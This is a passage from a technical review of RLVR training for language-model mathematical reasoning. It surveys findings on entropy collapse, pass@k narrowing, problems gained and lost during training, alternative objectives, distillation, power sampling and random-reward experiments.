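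Cui and colleagues restrain the few tokens with the highest covariance. At the first training step of one model, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65. Their Clip-Cov method drops a random selection of high-covariance tokens from the update, about two in every 10,000 tokens overall. Their KL-Cov method penalizes changes in the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. KL-Cov raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% under plain GRPO to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Clip-Cov reached 40.4% and 50.3%. All of these scores come from single answers or averages, so they don't measure performance at large k.

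Jin and colleagues reduce the weight of every token with a positive advantage. In the best-performing version, the weight rises by 0.05 whenever entropy is above 0.2 and falls by 0.05 whenever it is below. To check that correct answers drive entropy collapse, they also trained one model only on tokens with positive or zero advantages, and its entropy ended at 0.015. Entropy ended at 0.88 in another model trained only on tokens with negative or zero advantages.

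Clipping can make entropy collapse better or worse, but collapse also happens without it. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with eight updates per batch of rollouts to GRPO with only one. With a single update, the probabilities have not changed since the rollouts were sampled, so the clipping limits never apply. Entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero in both versions, mostly within 50 steps.

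Their remedy scales the two kinds of update until they balance. If the estimated decreases in entropy in a batch total 3 and the increases total 1, the method multiplies the decreases by 0.5 and the increases by 1.5, so both total 1.5. Xu and colleagues report better scores than existing methods on six mathematics benchmarks with two base models. The AIME scores are averages over 32 attempts, so they again measure pass@1. The method also used a learning rate 2.8 times that of the ordinary GRPO baseline, which made eight updates per batch, so the comparison with that baseline doesn't isolate the effect of balancing.

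### Entropy and pass@k

Jin and colleagues provide the best test of the link to narrowing, because they measured pass@64 as well as accuracy. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 19 ways, nearly all on the same set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks and pass@64 on IF-Eval, an instruction-following test that has little to do with mathematics.

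| Training | Final entropy | Maths pass@1 (%) | Maths pass@64 (%) | IF-Eval pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 80.5 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 72.9 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 66.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 69.1 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 | 68.4 |
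| Reweighted positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
| No negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 71.6 |
| No positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 62.1 |

In mathematics, Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and reweighting all raised pass@64 by 1.9 to 4.6 points over plain GRPO with four updates per batch, while pass@1 rose or fell by at most about 1.5 points. If these methods only made the model more accurate, one would expect pass@1 to gain more than pass@64. But making one update per batch instead of four did about as well as most of them. The differences are also small, since solving one more AIME problem raises the five-benchmark average by about 0.7 points.

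Across all 19 versions, the rank correlation between final entropy and maths pass@64, calculated from the published results, is about 0.72. The correlation with pass@1 is close to zero. Only two versions ended below the base model's pass@64, and they had the two lowest entropies. Above an entropy of about 0.1, higher entropy did not improve pass@64. Severe collapse seems to make a model unable to solve some problems it could solve before, while a moderate fall in entropy does not.

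Some narrowing does not show in the averages. On MATH-500, GRPO with four updates raised accuracy from 43.8% to 72.1% but lowered pass@64 from 95.6% to 90.8%, a net loss of 24 problems. With Clip-Cov, pass@64 was 95.8%. On AIME 2025, the same GRPO model went from solving 10 problems to solving 17. However, 64 attempts are too few to rule out the base model overtaking it at larger k, since the base model's pass@k may still be rising.

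Keeping entropy up during training on mathematics evidently did not protect abilities outside that subject. On IF-Eval, all 19 versions became more accurate but lost pass@64. The five with the largest losses, which included Clip-Higher and the version trained without positive advantages, all had a final entropy above 0.18. These entropy figures come from the mathematics training, so the variety of answers to other prompts may have changed differently.

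Results at larger k are scarce. Hao and colleagues' method, STEER, gives less weight to tokens with a large estimated effect on entropy in either direction. In their comparison on AIME 2024 and 2025, it had the best pass@256, pass@512 and pass@1024. This means that STEER narrows less than the other training methods, but only a comparison with the base model at the same k can show whether it narrows at all.

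Entropy collapse probably contributes to narrowing. When the rollouts for a hard problem are nearly identical, they are less likely to include a rare correct solution, so the group is more likely to be all wrong and teach the model nothing. The updates also shrink. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that limits the size of the policy gradient to twice the entropy. The paper therefore varies the clipping limits during training, for example to raise entropy in the first half and lower it in the second.

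Entropy can fall without any loss of ability. If a model has three ways of phrasing the same correct solution and settles on one, its entropy falls but its pass@k stays the same. Jin and colleagues' GRPO run with two updates per batch ended with an entropy of only 0.023, yet its maths pass@64 was 73.2%, well above the base model's. A fall in entropy also doesn't rule out new learning, since a model that acquired a new method and used it every time would have low entropy.

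High entropy may be useful variety or just noise. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) reports that it is concentrated on words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", and that models tend to check and correct themselves where entropy is high. Jin and colleagues gave such tokens extra advantage, which might be expected to preserve exploration, but entropy collapsed to 0.017. Accuracy was still the second highest of their 19 versions. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical report on training runs, one model kept its entropy but its accuracy fluctuated, while in other runs low entropy accompanied useful sharpening. The report recommends reading entropy alongside validation scores.

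### Whether the ceiling has held

Interventions by Cui and colleagues show that the ceiling depends on the algorithm. This conflicts with their treatment of a and b as properties of the model and the training data, which would make the ceiling the same for any algorithm. With the same 32-billion-parameter model and data, KL-Cov ended 6.4 points above plain GRPO on average and nearly doubled accuracy on AIME 2025, from 16.2% to 30.8%. Cui and colleagues also found no relationship between entropy level and accuracy when they controlled entropy directly.

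Jin and colleagues tested the relation more directly by holding entropy near its value before training. They used an entropy bonus that switches on only when entropy drops below a target of 0.366. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose from 10.0% to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% under plain GRPO, whereas it should hardly have improved based on the fitted curve. A model can therefore become much more accurate without a large drop in entropy.

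It is less clear how far the ceiling itself moves. On Jin and colleagues' five mathematics benchmarks, the same run averaged 45.4% against plain GRPO's 45.0%, and none of their 19 versions exceeded 45.7%. Hao and colleagues got a larger improvement with STEER from the same base model, 48.6% against 44.2% on six benchmarks, averaged over two training runs. The predicted ceiling describes where training tends to stop without intervention, and better methods can exceed it, slightly on some models and substantially on others.

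These scores don't measure how far accuracy could rise if training continued much longer with entropy under control. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) compares three ways of limiting entropy collapse, including Clip-Higher and an adaptive entropy bonus, and finds that all three help somewhat, which makes runs of thousands of steps more practical.

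## Which problems are lost and which are gained

An average pass@k score can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. Wu and colleagues found a small example in a language test with 50 problems. AceReason-Nemotron-7B and the distilled model it started from each solved 12 of them within 2,048 attempts, a pass@2048 of 24%. Ten of the 12 were the same, but after reinforcement learning the model solved two new problems and no longer solved two others.

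### Counting gains and losses

Wu and colleagues compared eight trained models with their starting models, problem by problem. All the starting models had already been through distillation or other fine-tuning. The table shows the seven text models:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
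| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Each model had between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts per problem, except OLMo-2, which had 256. Every model lost more problems than it gained, though most kept well over 90% of the problems the starting model could solve. The eighth model, which handles images, gained three problems and lost four.

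The researchers call the solvable set a model's "empirical support". Strictly, a distribution's support is everything with a probability above zero, which for a language model is almost any text. Training can hardly change that, but it can make a correct answer common enough to appear in a sample, or too rare to. If a model fails a problem 8,192 times in a row, its success rate is below 0.037% with 95% confidence, low enough to treat the problem as unsolvable in practice. The "invisible leash" in the paper's title refers to how trained models tend to become more reliable on problems the starting model could already solve, but rarely solve others.

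Some of the problems lost in mathematics are probably ones the starting model had solved by lucky guesses. Random guessing would almost certainly produce the right answer to an AIME problem within 8,192 attempts, and a model whose wrong answers vary more is right by luck more often. ProRL-1.5B's final answers varied much less than its starting model's, with an entropy of 0.66 against 1.30, even though its individual token choices had become slightly more random. Luck is a less likely explanation for the losses in code, where ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained ten problems and lost 21 on one version of LiveCodeBench.

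Wu and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on the models' own samples, measuring the models' perplexity on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is 1 if a model predicts every token with certainty and higher if the text is less expected. On AIME 2024 problems that only the starting model solved, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 to 2.12 after reinforcement learning. On the few OlympiadBench problems that only ProRL solved, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. This suggests that the model moved away from some correct reasoning and towards other correct reasoning. However, perplexity also rose on problems that neither model solved, so a general change in writing style may explain part of the increase.

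### Early gains and later losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a purely pretrained model, on the roughly 7,500 problems of the MATH training set for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with eight rollouts per problem. The table gives average scores on two benchmarks that were not part of the training, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench:

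| | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7 | 70.6 |

Nearly all of the gain in pass@1 came in the first five epochs, along with about half of the loss in pass@256. The other 15 epochs raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.6 points. By the end, the model was training mostly on problems it could already solve almost every time, as the share of training problems with at least seven correct rollouts out of eight had risen from 16% to 64%.

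Chen and colleagues then counted problems on these two benchmarks and AIME 2025. Of 976 problems, the base model solved 711 at least once in 256 attempts and failed the other 265. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and failed 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved, for a net loss of 114 problems.

Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a DAPO run that started from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. On OlympiadBench, gained problems fell from 13 at step 30 to 5 at step 300, while lost problems rose from 22 to 61.

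Many of these changes could be chance. A problem that a model solves once in 256 attempts may well go unsolved in the next 256. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how often an unchanged success rate would produce an apparent gain. If a problem has c successes across both sets of 256 attempts combined, the chance that all of them fall in the later set is

C(256, c) / C(512, c)

This is 50% for one success, 25% for two, 3.1% for five and 0.7% for seven. The same formula applies to apparent losses. At epoch 20, only three of the 38 gains had at least five successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses.

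The net loss is real, because if no success rates had changed, chance would move about as many problems into the solvable set as out of it. The evidence for gains is much weaker. Chen and colleagues conclude that RLVR expands what the model can solve, but only three of 265 problems pass their own test at the end of training. Eleven problems reached five successes at one or more of the six checkpoints they evaluated, though checking six times also makes it more likely that a problem reaches five by chance.

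Even a real gain here may not mean that reinforcement learning created new reasoning. A problem with no successes in 256 attempts could still have a success rate as high as 1.2%, not far below the 2% rate of a problem with five successes. Some gains may also come from formatting. The problem counts imply a base pass@256 of about 73%, while the paper's main results, which accept a correct answer in any box in the response, imply about 78%. If the counts used a stricter rule, a model could appear to gain a problem just by learning where to put its answer.

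### Why most updates cannot add problems

Chen and colleagues explain the decline by asking how much pass@256 could still improve on each training problem. If one rollout in eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and

pass@256 = 1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1 − 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵

The problem is already in the solvable set, so no further training on it can enlarge the set. The same follows from the rate at which pass@k grows with the success rate p:

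d(pass@k)/dp = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For k = 256, this is 256 at p = 0 but only about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. An update can therefore enlarge the solvable set only if it is on a problem with no correct rollouts. All other updates still make the model favour the solutions it already samples most, which can make rare solutions to other problems even rarer. Chen and colleagues call such updates overtraining with respect to pass@256.

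But one success in eight is only a rough estimate. A problem with a success rate of 0.2% produces at least one success in 1.6% of groups, and its pass@256 is only about 40%. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues average the growth rate over the values of p that could have produced the result, assuming initially that every value is equally likely. The average is 8.7 after no successes, 0.27 after one and less than 0.01 after two or more. Success rates on hard problems cluster near zero, so 0.27 is probably too low, but problems with no successes still have the most room to improve.

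An update can also be useful without making a new problem solvable. If training on easier problems is making a rare solution rarer, reinforcing that solution when it appears may keep the problem solvable. The argument about which updates can enlarge the solvable set doesn't show that all other updates are harmful.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea by training separate versions of the model, each only on groups with exactly zero, one, four or eight correct rollouts. The version trained on groups with no correct rollouts had a higher pass@256 than the base model on difficult benchmarks. In the other versions pass@256 fell, and it fell further when the groups contained more correct rollouts.

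GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose answers are all wrong, so this experiment instead gave each correct answer a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, without subtracting the group's average. The zero-success version never reinforced a correct answer. It only made sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for alternatives, some of them correct. The result, from a single training run per version, shows that reinforcement learning can raise pass@256 above the base model's level. The gain seems to come more from making attempts more varied than from teaching the model a new method.

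The zero-success groups also contained many problems the model could already solve. For a problem with a pass@256 of 99%, all eight rollouts fail 87% of the time.

### Missing evidence on rarely solved problems

Zhou also traces narrowing to small groups of rollouts, but focuses on the rarely solved problems themselves. Exactly maximizing reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model cannot cause narrowing, because it makes every correct answer to a problem more likely by the same factor. Suppose the base model solves a problem by one method 0.9% of the time and by another 0.1% of the time. If training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 49, the two methods rise to about 29.8% and 3.3%. Wu and colleagues prove that pass@k cannot fall at any k under this kind of reweighting.

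Real training has to find correct answers by sampling instead. If a problem has a success rate of 1%, 92.3% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer. Over 20 epochs the model generates 160 rollouts for the problem, and there is still a 20% chance that all of them are wrong.

That calculation uses a constant success rate of 1%. If updates from other problems reduce it to 0.1% after five epochs, the chance of never sampling a correct answer rises to 59%. The model's chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 23%, so the problem can drop out of the solvable set even though no update rewarded a wrong answer to it.

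Finite sampling explains only part of this, though. An all-wrong group leaves the success rate unchanged, so something else has to lower it. The most likely cause is that problems share parameters, which Liu's theorem also identifies. With shared parameters, even exact gradients could lower the success rate on a hard problem while raising it on several easier ones.

In a single-author workshop paper, Zhou used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B three times on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Zhou sorted 3,000 test problems by the base model's success rate, using a separate set of base-model answers so that luck in the sorting would not bias the comparison. On problems with success rates between about 0.2% and 10%, pass@256 fell by 39 points. Across the whole benchmark, it fell only from 69.1% to 68.3%, while pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%.

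The size of that loss is uncertain because the published counts conflict. One table lists an average of 654 lost problems among the rarely solved ones alone, while another lists 201 among all problems. Chen and colleagues' counts better support the claim that losses concentrate on rarely solved problems. Of the 152 problems their model had lost by epoch 20, the base model had solved 120 at most four times in 256 attempts. Chance explains some of these losses, but chance would also have produced a similar number of gains.

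Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, also broke down the effect of RLVR by difficulty. They grouped problems by how many of a base model's 256 answers were correct, then measured how the success rate changed. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on its training problems:

| Correct answers by the base model, out of 256 | Average change in success rate (percentage points) |
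|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 |
| 1–4 | +0.6 |
| 17–64 | +24.7 |
| 65–128 | +36.6 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that RLVR improves performance on easier problems at the expense of the hardest ones. The table supports the first half of this conclusion but not the second, because the hardest groups also improved slightly. In the second group, where base success rates were between 0.4% and 1.6%, a gain of 0.6 points is a large relative improvement.

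The paper's evidence that training sacrifices some problems is that the trained model never solved three of the 18 test problems the base model had solved one to four times. But a problem with a true success rate of two in 256 has a 13% chance of going unsolved in a new set of 256 attempts, so two or three such losses among 18 problems would be unsurprising even without training. Pass@256 on the whole test fell from 97.2% to 97.0%, a difference of one problem in 500.

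### Objectives that give hard problems more weight

Narrowing might come from reinforcement learning itself or from the objective developers usually choose for it. One way to find out is to change the objective while keeping the model, data and automatic checks the same.

The usual objective is the average success rate. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which to change the parameters to increase it fastest, and for the success rate p on one problem it is

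∇p = p ∇log p

Here ∇log p is the average direction that makes the problem's correct answers more likely. Because of the factor p, a problem solved 1% of the time gets a fiftieth of the weight of one solved 50% of the time. Maximizing log p removes this factor, so raising a success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising one from 40% to 80%.

This is a likelihood objective like the one used in pretraining, except that it maximizes the probability of any correct answer instead of a particular text. It also combines pass@k at every k:

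∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

The average success rate includes only the first of these terms. An objective can also target pass@k at one chosen k, which multiplies ∇p by k(1 − p)^(k−1). The table below gives the multiplier on ∇p under several objectives, calculated from these formulas. Maximizing the average success rate gives a multiplier of 1.

| Success rate | GRPO, groups of 8 | Pass@16 | log p, exact | log p, estimated from 8 rollouts |
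|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.0005 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 13.8 | 100 | 7.7 |
| 0.1% | 2.6 | 15.8 | 1,000 | 8.0 |

GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage, but with groups of eight this favours hard problems only slightly. The log objective would favour them far more if its gradient were known exactly. In practice, training can estimate that gradient by averaging over the correct rollouts in a group, but a group with no correct rollouts contributes nothing. With eight rollouts, the multiplier on hard problems can never exceed eight on average, so a better objective does not make up for a lack of correct rollouts.

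Chen and colleagues tested an objective based on pass@k. Their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by how much pass@16 could still improve, given its number of correct rollouts. A problem with no successes gets about 67% of the total weight, one with a single success 23%, and one with two or three much less. The method ignores problems with four or more successes. The table compares pass@256 after this training with pass@256 after ordinary training on average reward:

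| Benchmark | Base model (%) | Average reward (%) | Boundary gating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Pass@1 was at most 2.5 points lower than with the best other method they tried, and still well above the base model's. Training on the same problems with the same automatic checks therefore need not cause narrowing, which counts against the view that reinforcement learning inherently causes it. But on three of the four benchmarks, the method only brought pass@256 back to about the base model's level. On the fourth, AIME, the increase was three problems in a single run.

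The methods being compared also differ in more than their weighting. Boundary gating reduces the reward for correct answers to 0.3 and penalizes answers in all-wrong groups, while GRPO and the log objective do neither. Much simpler changes also recovered part of the loss. When Chen and colleagues used the same reduced reward but ignored problems with at least six correct rollouts, MinervaMath pass@256 reached 80.8%.

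Zhou's remedy treats hard problems in almost the opposite way to Chen and colleagues' method, which gives them the most weight. If the base model fails a training problem in all eight of its attempts, Zhou applies no reward to it and only penalizes the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. Averaged over three runs, this raised pass@256 on Omni-MATH to 73.0%, compared with 68.3% under GRPO, and pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0%. Both methods keep the model from settling on its most likely wrong answers to hard problems, and this may matter more than the extra weight in Chen and colleagues' method.

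A cleaner test would change only the objective, from average reward to log p, and compare the trained model with the base model at large k. It would also need many more rollouts, because at a success rate of 1%, a group needs about 300 rollouts to have a 95% chance of containing a correct answer.

Chen and colleagues cite Yu's (2025) argument that pass@k is better used to diagnose exploration than as a training objective. For any single problem, the gradients of pass@1, pass@k and log p point in the same direction and differ only in length. These objectives can shift weight from easy problems to hard ones, but they cannot supply a correct solution that the model never samples.

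### What distillation adds

Distillation can supply such solutions, because a stronger model writes them. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model even at large k. They attributed this to new reasoning patterns learned from its teacher. Kim and colleagues suspected that the teacher's knowledge mattered more and tried to separate its effect from that of the reasoning patterns.

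Kim and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with two distilled versions of it. One was DeepSeek's, trained on 800,000 answers. They made the other themselves, using only training problems that the base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts. For each problem, they trained the model on up to four correct answers from a stronger model, QwQ-32B. They wanted to teach it how a better model reasons without teaching it any mathematics it lacked.

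DeepSeek's version improved at every level of difficulty. On AIME 2025 its pass@256 was 70.0%, against 56.7% for the base model, a difference of four problems. The base model was still at 56.7% after 512 attempts. The second version shows that narrowing can happen without any reinforcement learning. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60% to 68%, but its pass@k curve met the base model's at large k and then fell below it. It never solved seven of the 18 test problems that the base model had solved one to four times, which is more than chance would normally produce.

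Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation expands the set of problems a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new knowledge, because the two distilled models had different teachers and one learned from at least 25 times as many answers as the other. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts is also weak evidence that the student already knew every step in the teacher's solution. More varied examples of good reasoning could have produced the same difference, so Yue and colleagues' explanation remains possible.

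Wu and colleagues compared supervised training and RLVR on more closely matched data, using each to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of mathematics problems, DeepMath-103K. On OlympiadBench and Minerva combined, supervised training gained 77 problems and lost 43 at 256 attempts, while RLVR with DAPO gained 37 and lost 95. DAPO still scored higher on a single attempt at Minerva, 40.8% against 36.0%. The base model could evidently learn to solve more of these problems, but under RLVR it had only its own attempts to learn from.

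## Recovering the RL gain from the base model

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, other methods should produce much of the same improvement in the base model. Researchers have tried sampling its answers differently, forcing its first words, rewarding it at random and letting the trained model make a few of its choices. They usually measure the share of the trained model's gain in pass@1 that the altered base model recovers. A high share is good evidence of elicitation only if the intervention adds little from outside the base model, and the experiments differ greatly in how much they add.

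### Power sampling

Power sampling uses only the base model's probabilities. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) draw whole answers from the base distribution raised to a power α greater than 1, so an answer x that the base model writes with probability p(x) is drawn with probability proportional to p(x)^α. They found that α = 4 worked best.

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a problem, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Their fourth powers are 0.1296 and 0.0256, which become 0.835 and 0.165 after rescaling to add up to 1. Accuracy rises from 60% to 83.5% if the more likely answer is correct, but falls from 40% to 16.5% if the other one is. Power sampling therefore helps only where the base model tends to give correct answers higher probability than wrong ones.

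Lowering the sampling temperature also favours likely text, but it works one token at a time. Suppose the 0.6 in the example is made up of two answers that each have probability 0.3 and begin with the same word. At a temperature of 1/4, the model chooses that word 83.5% of the time, so it gives the most probable answer, which has probability 0.4, only 16.5% of the time. Power sampling weights complete answers, 0.4^4 against 2 × 0.3^4, and gives the most probable answer 61% of the time. Karan and Du use a similar example to argue that power sampling suits reasoning, where a step can look likely but lead only to unlikely continuations.

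Exact power sampling would require adding up p(x)^α over every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that make repeated random changes to a sample until it behaves like a draw from the desired distribution. Their algorithm picks a random position in a draft answer and has the model rewrite everything from there. It accepts the rewrite x′ in place of the draft x with probability

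min{ 1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)] }

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the draft is x. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, the algorithm accepts a rewrite half as probable as the draft one time in 16. The algorithm builds an answer in blocks of 192 tokens and attempts ten rewrites after adding each block. It never checks whether the answer is correct. On MATH-500, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

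These are the results in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with a version that Karan and Du trained by GRPO on mathematics problems only:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (coding) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling recovers 87% of the GRPO gain on MATH-500 and outperforms GRPO in coding. But low temperature alone recovers 67% of the MATH-500 gain, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on comparing whole answers. The largest lead over GRPO that Karan and Du report, 73.2% against 13.4% on HumanEval, is also weak evidence, because it comes from Phi-3.5-mini, an instruction-tuned model that GRPO barely improved in mathematics and made worse at coding.

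On MATH-500, power sampling had a higher pass@k than GRPO at every k above 1, and a higher pass@k than the base model until the two curves met at large k. It made the base model more reliable without narrowing or widening the range of problems it could solve at large k, as one would expect from elicitation. The result also fits Yue and colleagues' finding that trained models tend to write answers that already have high probability under the base model.

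Later work suggests that the exact power distribution matters less than choosing text to which the base model assigns high probability. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with a look-ahead method that needs less compute, and reports slightly higher scores. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) examines another group of samplers, which develop several partial answers at once. It reports that a simple method that periodically keeps the most probable partial answers reproduced most of their gains. These results change little for the question of elicitation, since all these methods rely on the base model's probabilities.

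### Power sampling on harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested power sampling on competition problems that the base model rarely solves. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, after removing any that also appeared in AIME 2022 or 2023. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%, averaged over 16 attempts per problem.

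Power sampling recovered essentially none of this gain beyond greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. Each method could generate up to 8,192 tokens. On AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.75%, greedy decoding 13.33% and the trained model 22.92%. On the 90 earlier problems, power sampling and ordinary sampling both scored 10.00%, and greedy decoding scored 11.11%. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling did worse than greedy decoding on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

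On MATH-500, power sampling helped all three base models that Zhang and colleagues tried, but it recovered only 18% to 27% of the RL gain. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's 87% comes from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues measured gains relative to sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already favours likely text. Karan and Du's method also recovers less of the gain, about 61%, when measured relative to low-temperature sampling.

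The failure on AIME has two plausible explanations. One is that the correct answer to a hard problem is usually not the most probable one, so favouring probable answers cannot help, as when accuracy fell to 16.5%. The other is that the sampler worked badly on long answers. Compared with ordinary sampling, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a method that favours probable text may also favour repetition.

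Zhang and colleagues also kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block while allowing much longer answers, so each block was 512 tokens long instead of 192. Karan and Du point out that larger blocks need more rewrites. The experiment therefore shows that this sampler doesn't reproduce the RL gain on hard problems with this much compute, but a better sampler might recover more. In a conference presentation of their paper, Karan and Du say that how far sharpening dominates can depend on the setting.

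### Fixed openings

The trained model in Zhang and colleagues' experiment usually began its responses with "Alright, I have this problem". When they made the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest itself, its pass@1 on AIME rose from 10.00% to 13.23%, which is 35% of the RL gain. Its pass@16 rose from 30% to 35%. Because the added opening was the same for every problem, it cannot have contained information about how to solve any particular one.

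The 35% is a rough estimate. Forcing "Alright, I" gave a pass@1 of only 11.61%, or 17% of the gain, and the base model's pass@1 varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs. Some of the improvement may also come from format, because the base model's most probable first token was often "Assistant", which continues the chat layout instead of starting a solution.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect from a fixed opening. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was made to begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The model could not run code, so it wrote a program and predicted its output. It already did this in 65% of its answers without the fixed opening, and its accuracy was 60.9% on those answers and 28.0% on the rest. The largest gains came in this model and its smaller version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, both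 of which already reasoned well in code. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

### Random and wrong rewards

Shao and colleagues' main experiment used reinforcement learning but removed the useful information from the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only how they rewarded its answers. The table shows the gains on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain (percentage points) |
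|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the starting model often gave | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so most of a large gain on this test can come from changing how often the model uses abilities it already has. But the same rewards mostly failed in other model families. Only rewarding correct answers substantially improved the OLMo2 models, and rewarding answers at random or rewarding wrong answers left most Llama models unchanged or worse.

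Shao and colleagues show that random rewards can have a consistent effect even though the average advantage is zero, because GRPO's clipping limits leave a net push towards behaviour that is already common. Under random rewards, the share of answers using code rose from 65% to about 95%. When they removed clipping, training no longer improved accuracy reliably.

Using code more often cannot explain the whole gain. If the model had used code in every answer and been right 60.9% of the time, its accuracy would have risen by 11.5 points, just over half of the 21.4-point gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that less repetition may also have contributed.

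Other researchers dispute the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that such results are unreliable because of contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, cites strong evidence of contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of training on random rewards with clipping mainly to changes in entropy. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

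Results on newer problems suggest that MATH-500 exaggerates what uninformative rewards can do. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which was released after the model's training cutoff, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Many RLVR experiments, including several on entropy and lost problems, start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A 20-point gain on MATH-500 with this model is weak evidence that reinforcement learning taught it anything. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

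Correct rewards may still do more than random ones. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding correct answers first increased the use of code and then reduced it, as the model became more accurate when reasoning in ordinary language. This suggests that the later improvement came from something other than code use, the habit that random rewards had strengthened.

### Steering the base model's reasoning

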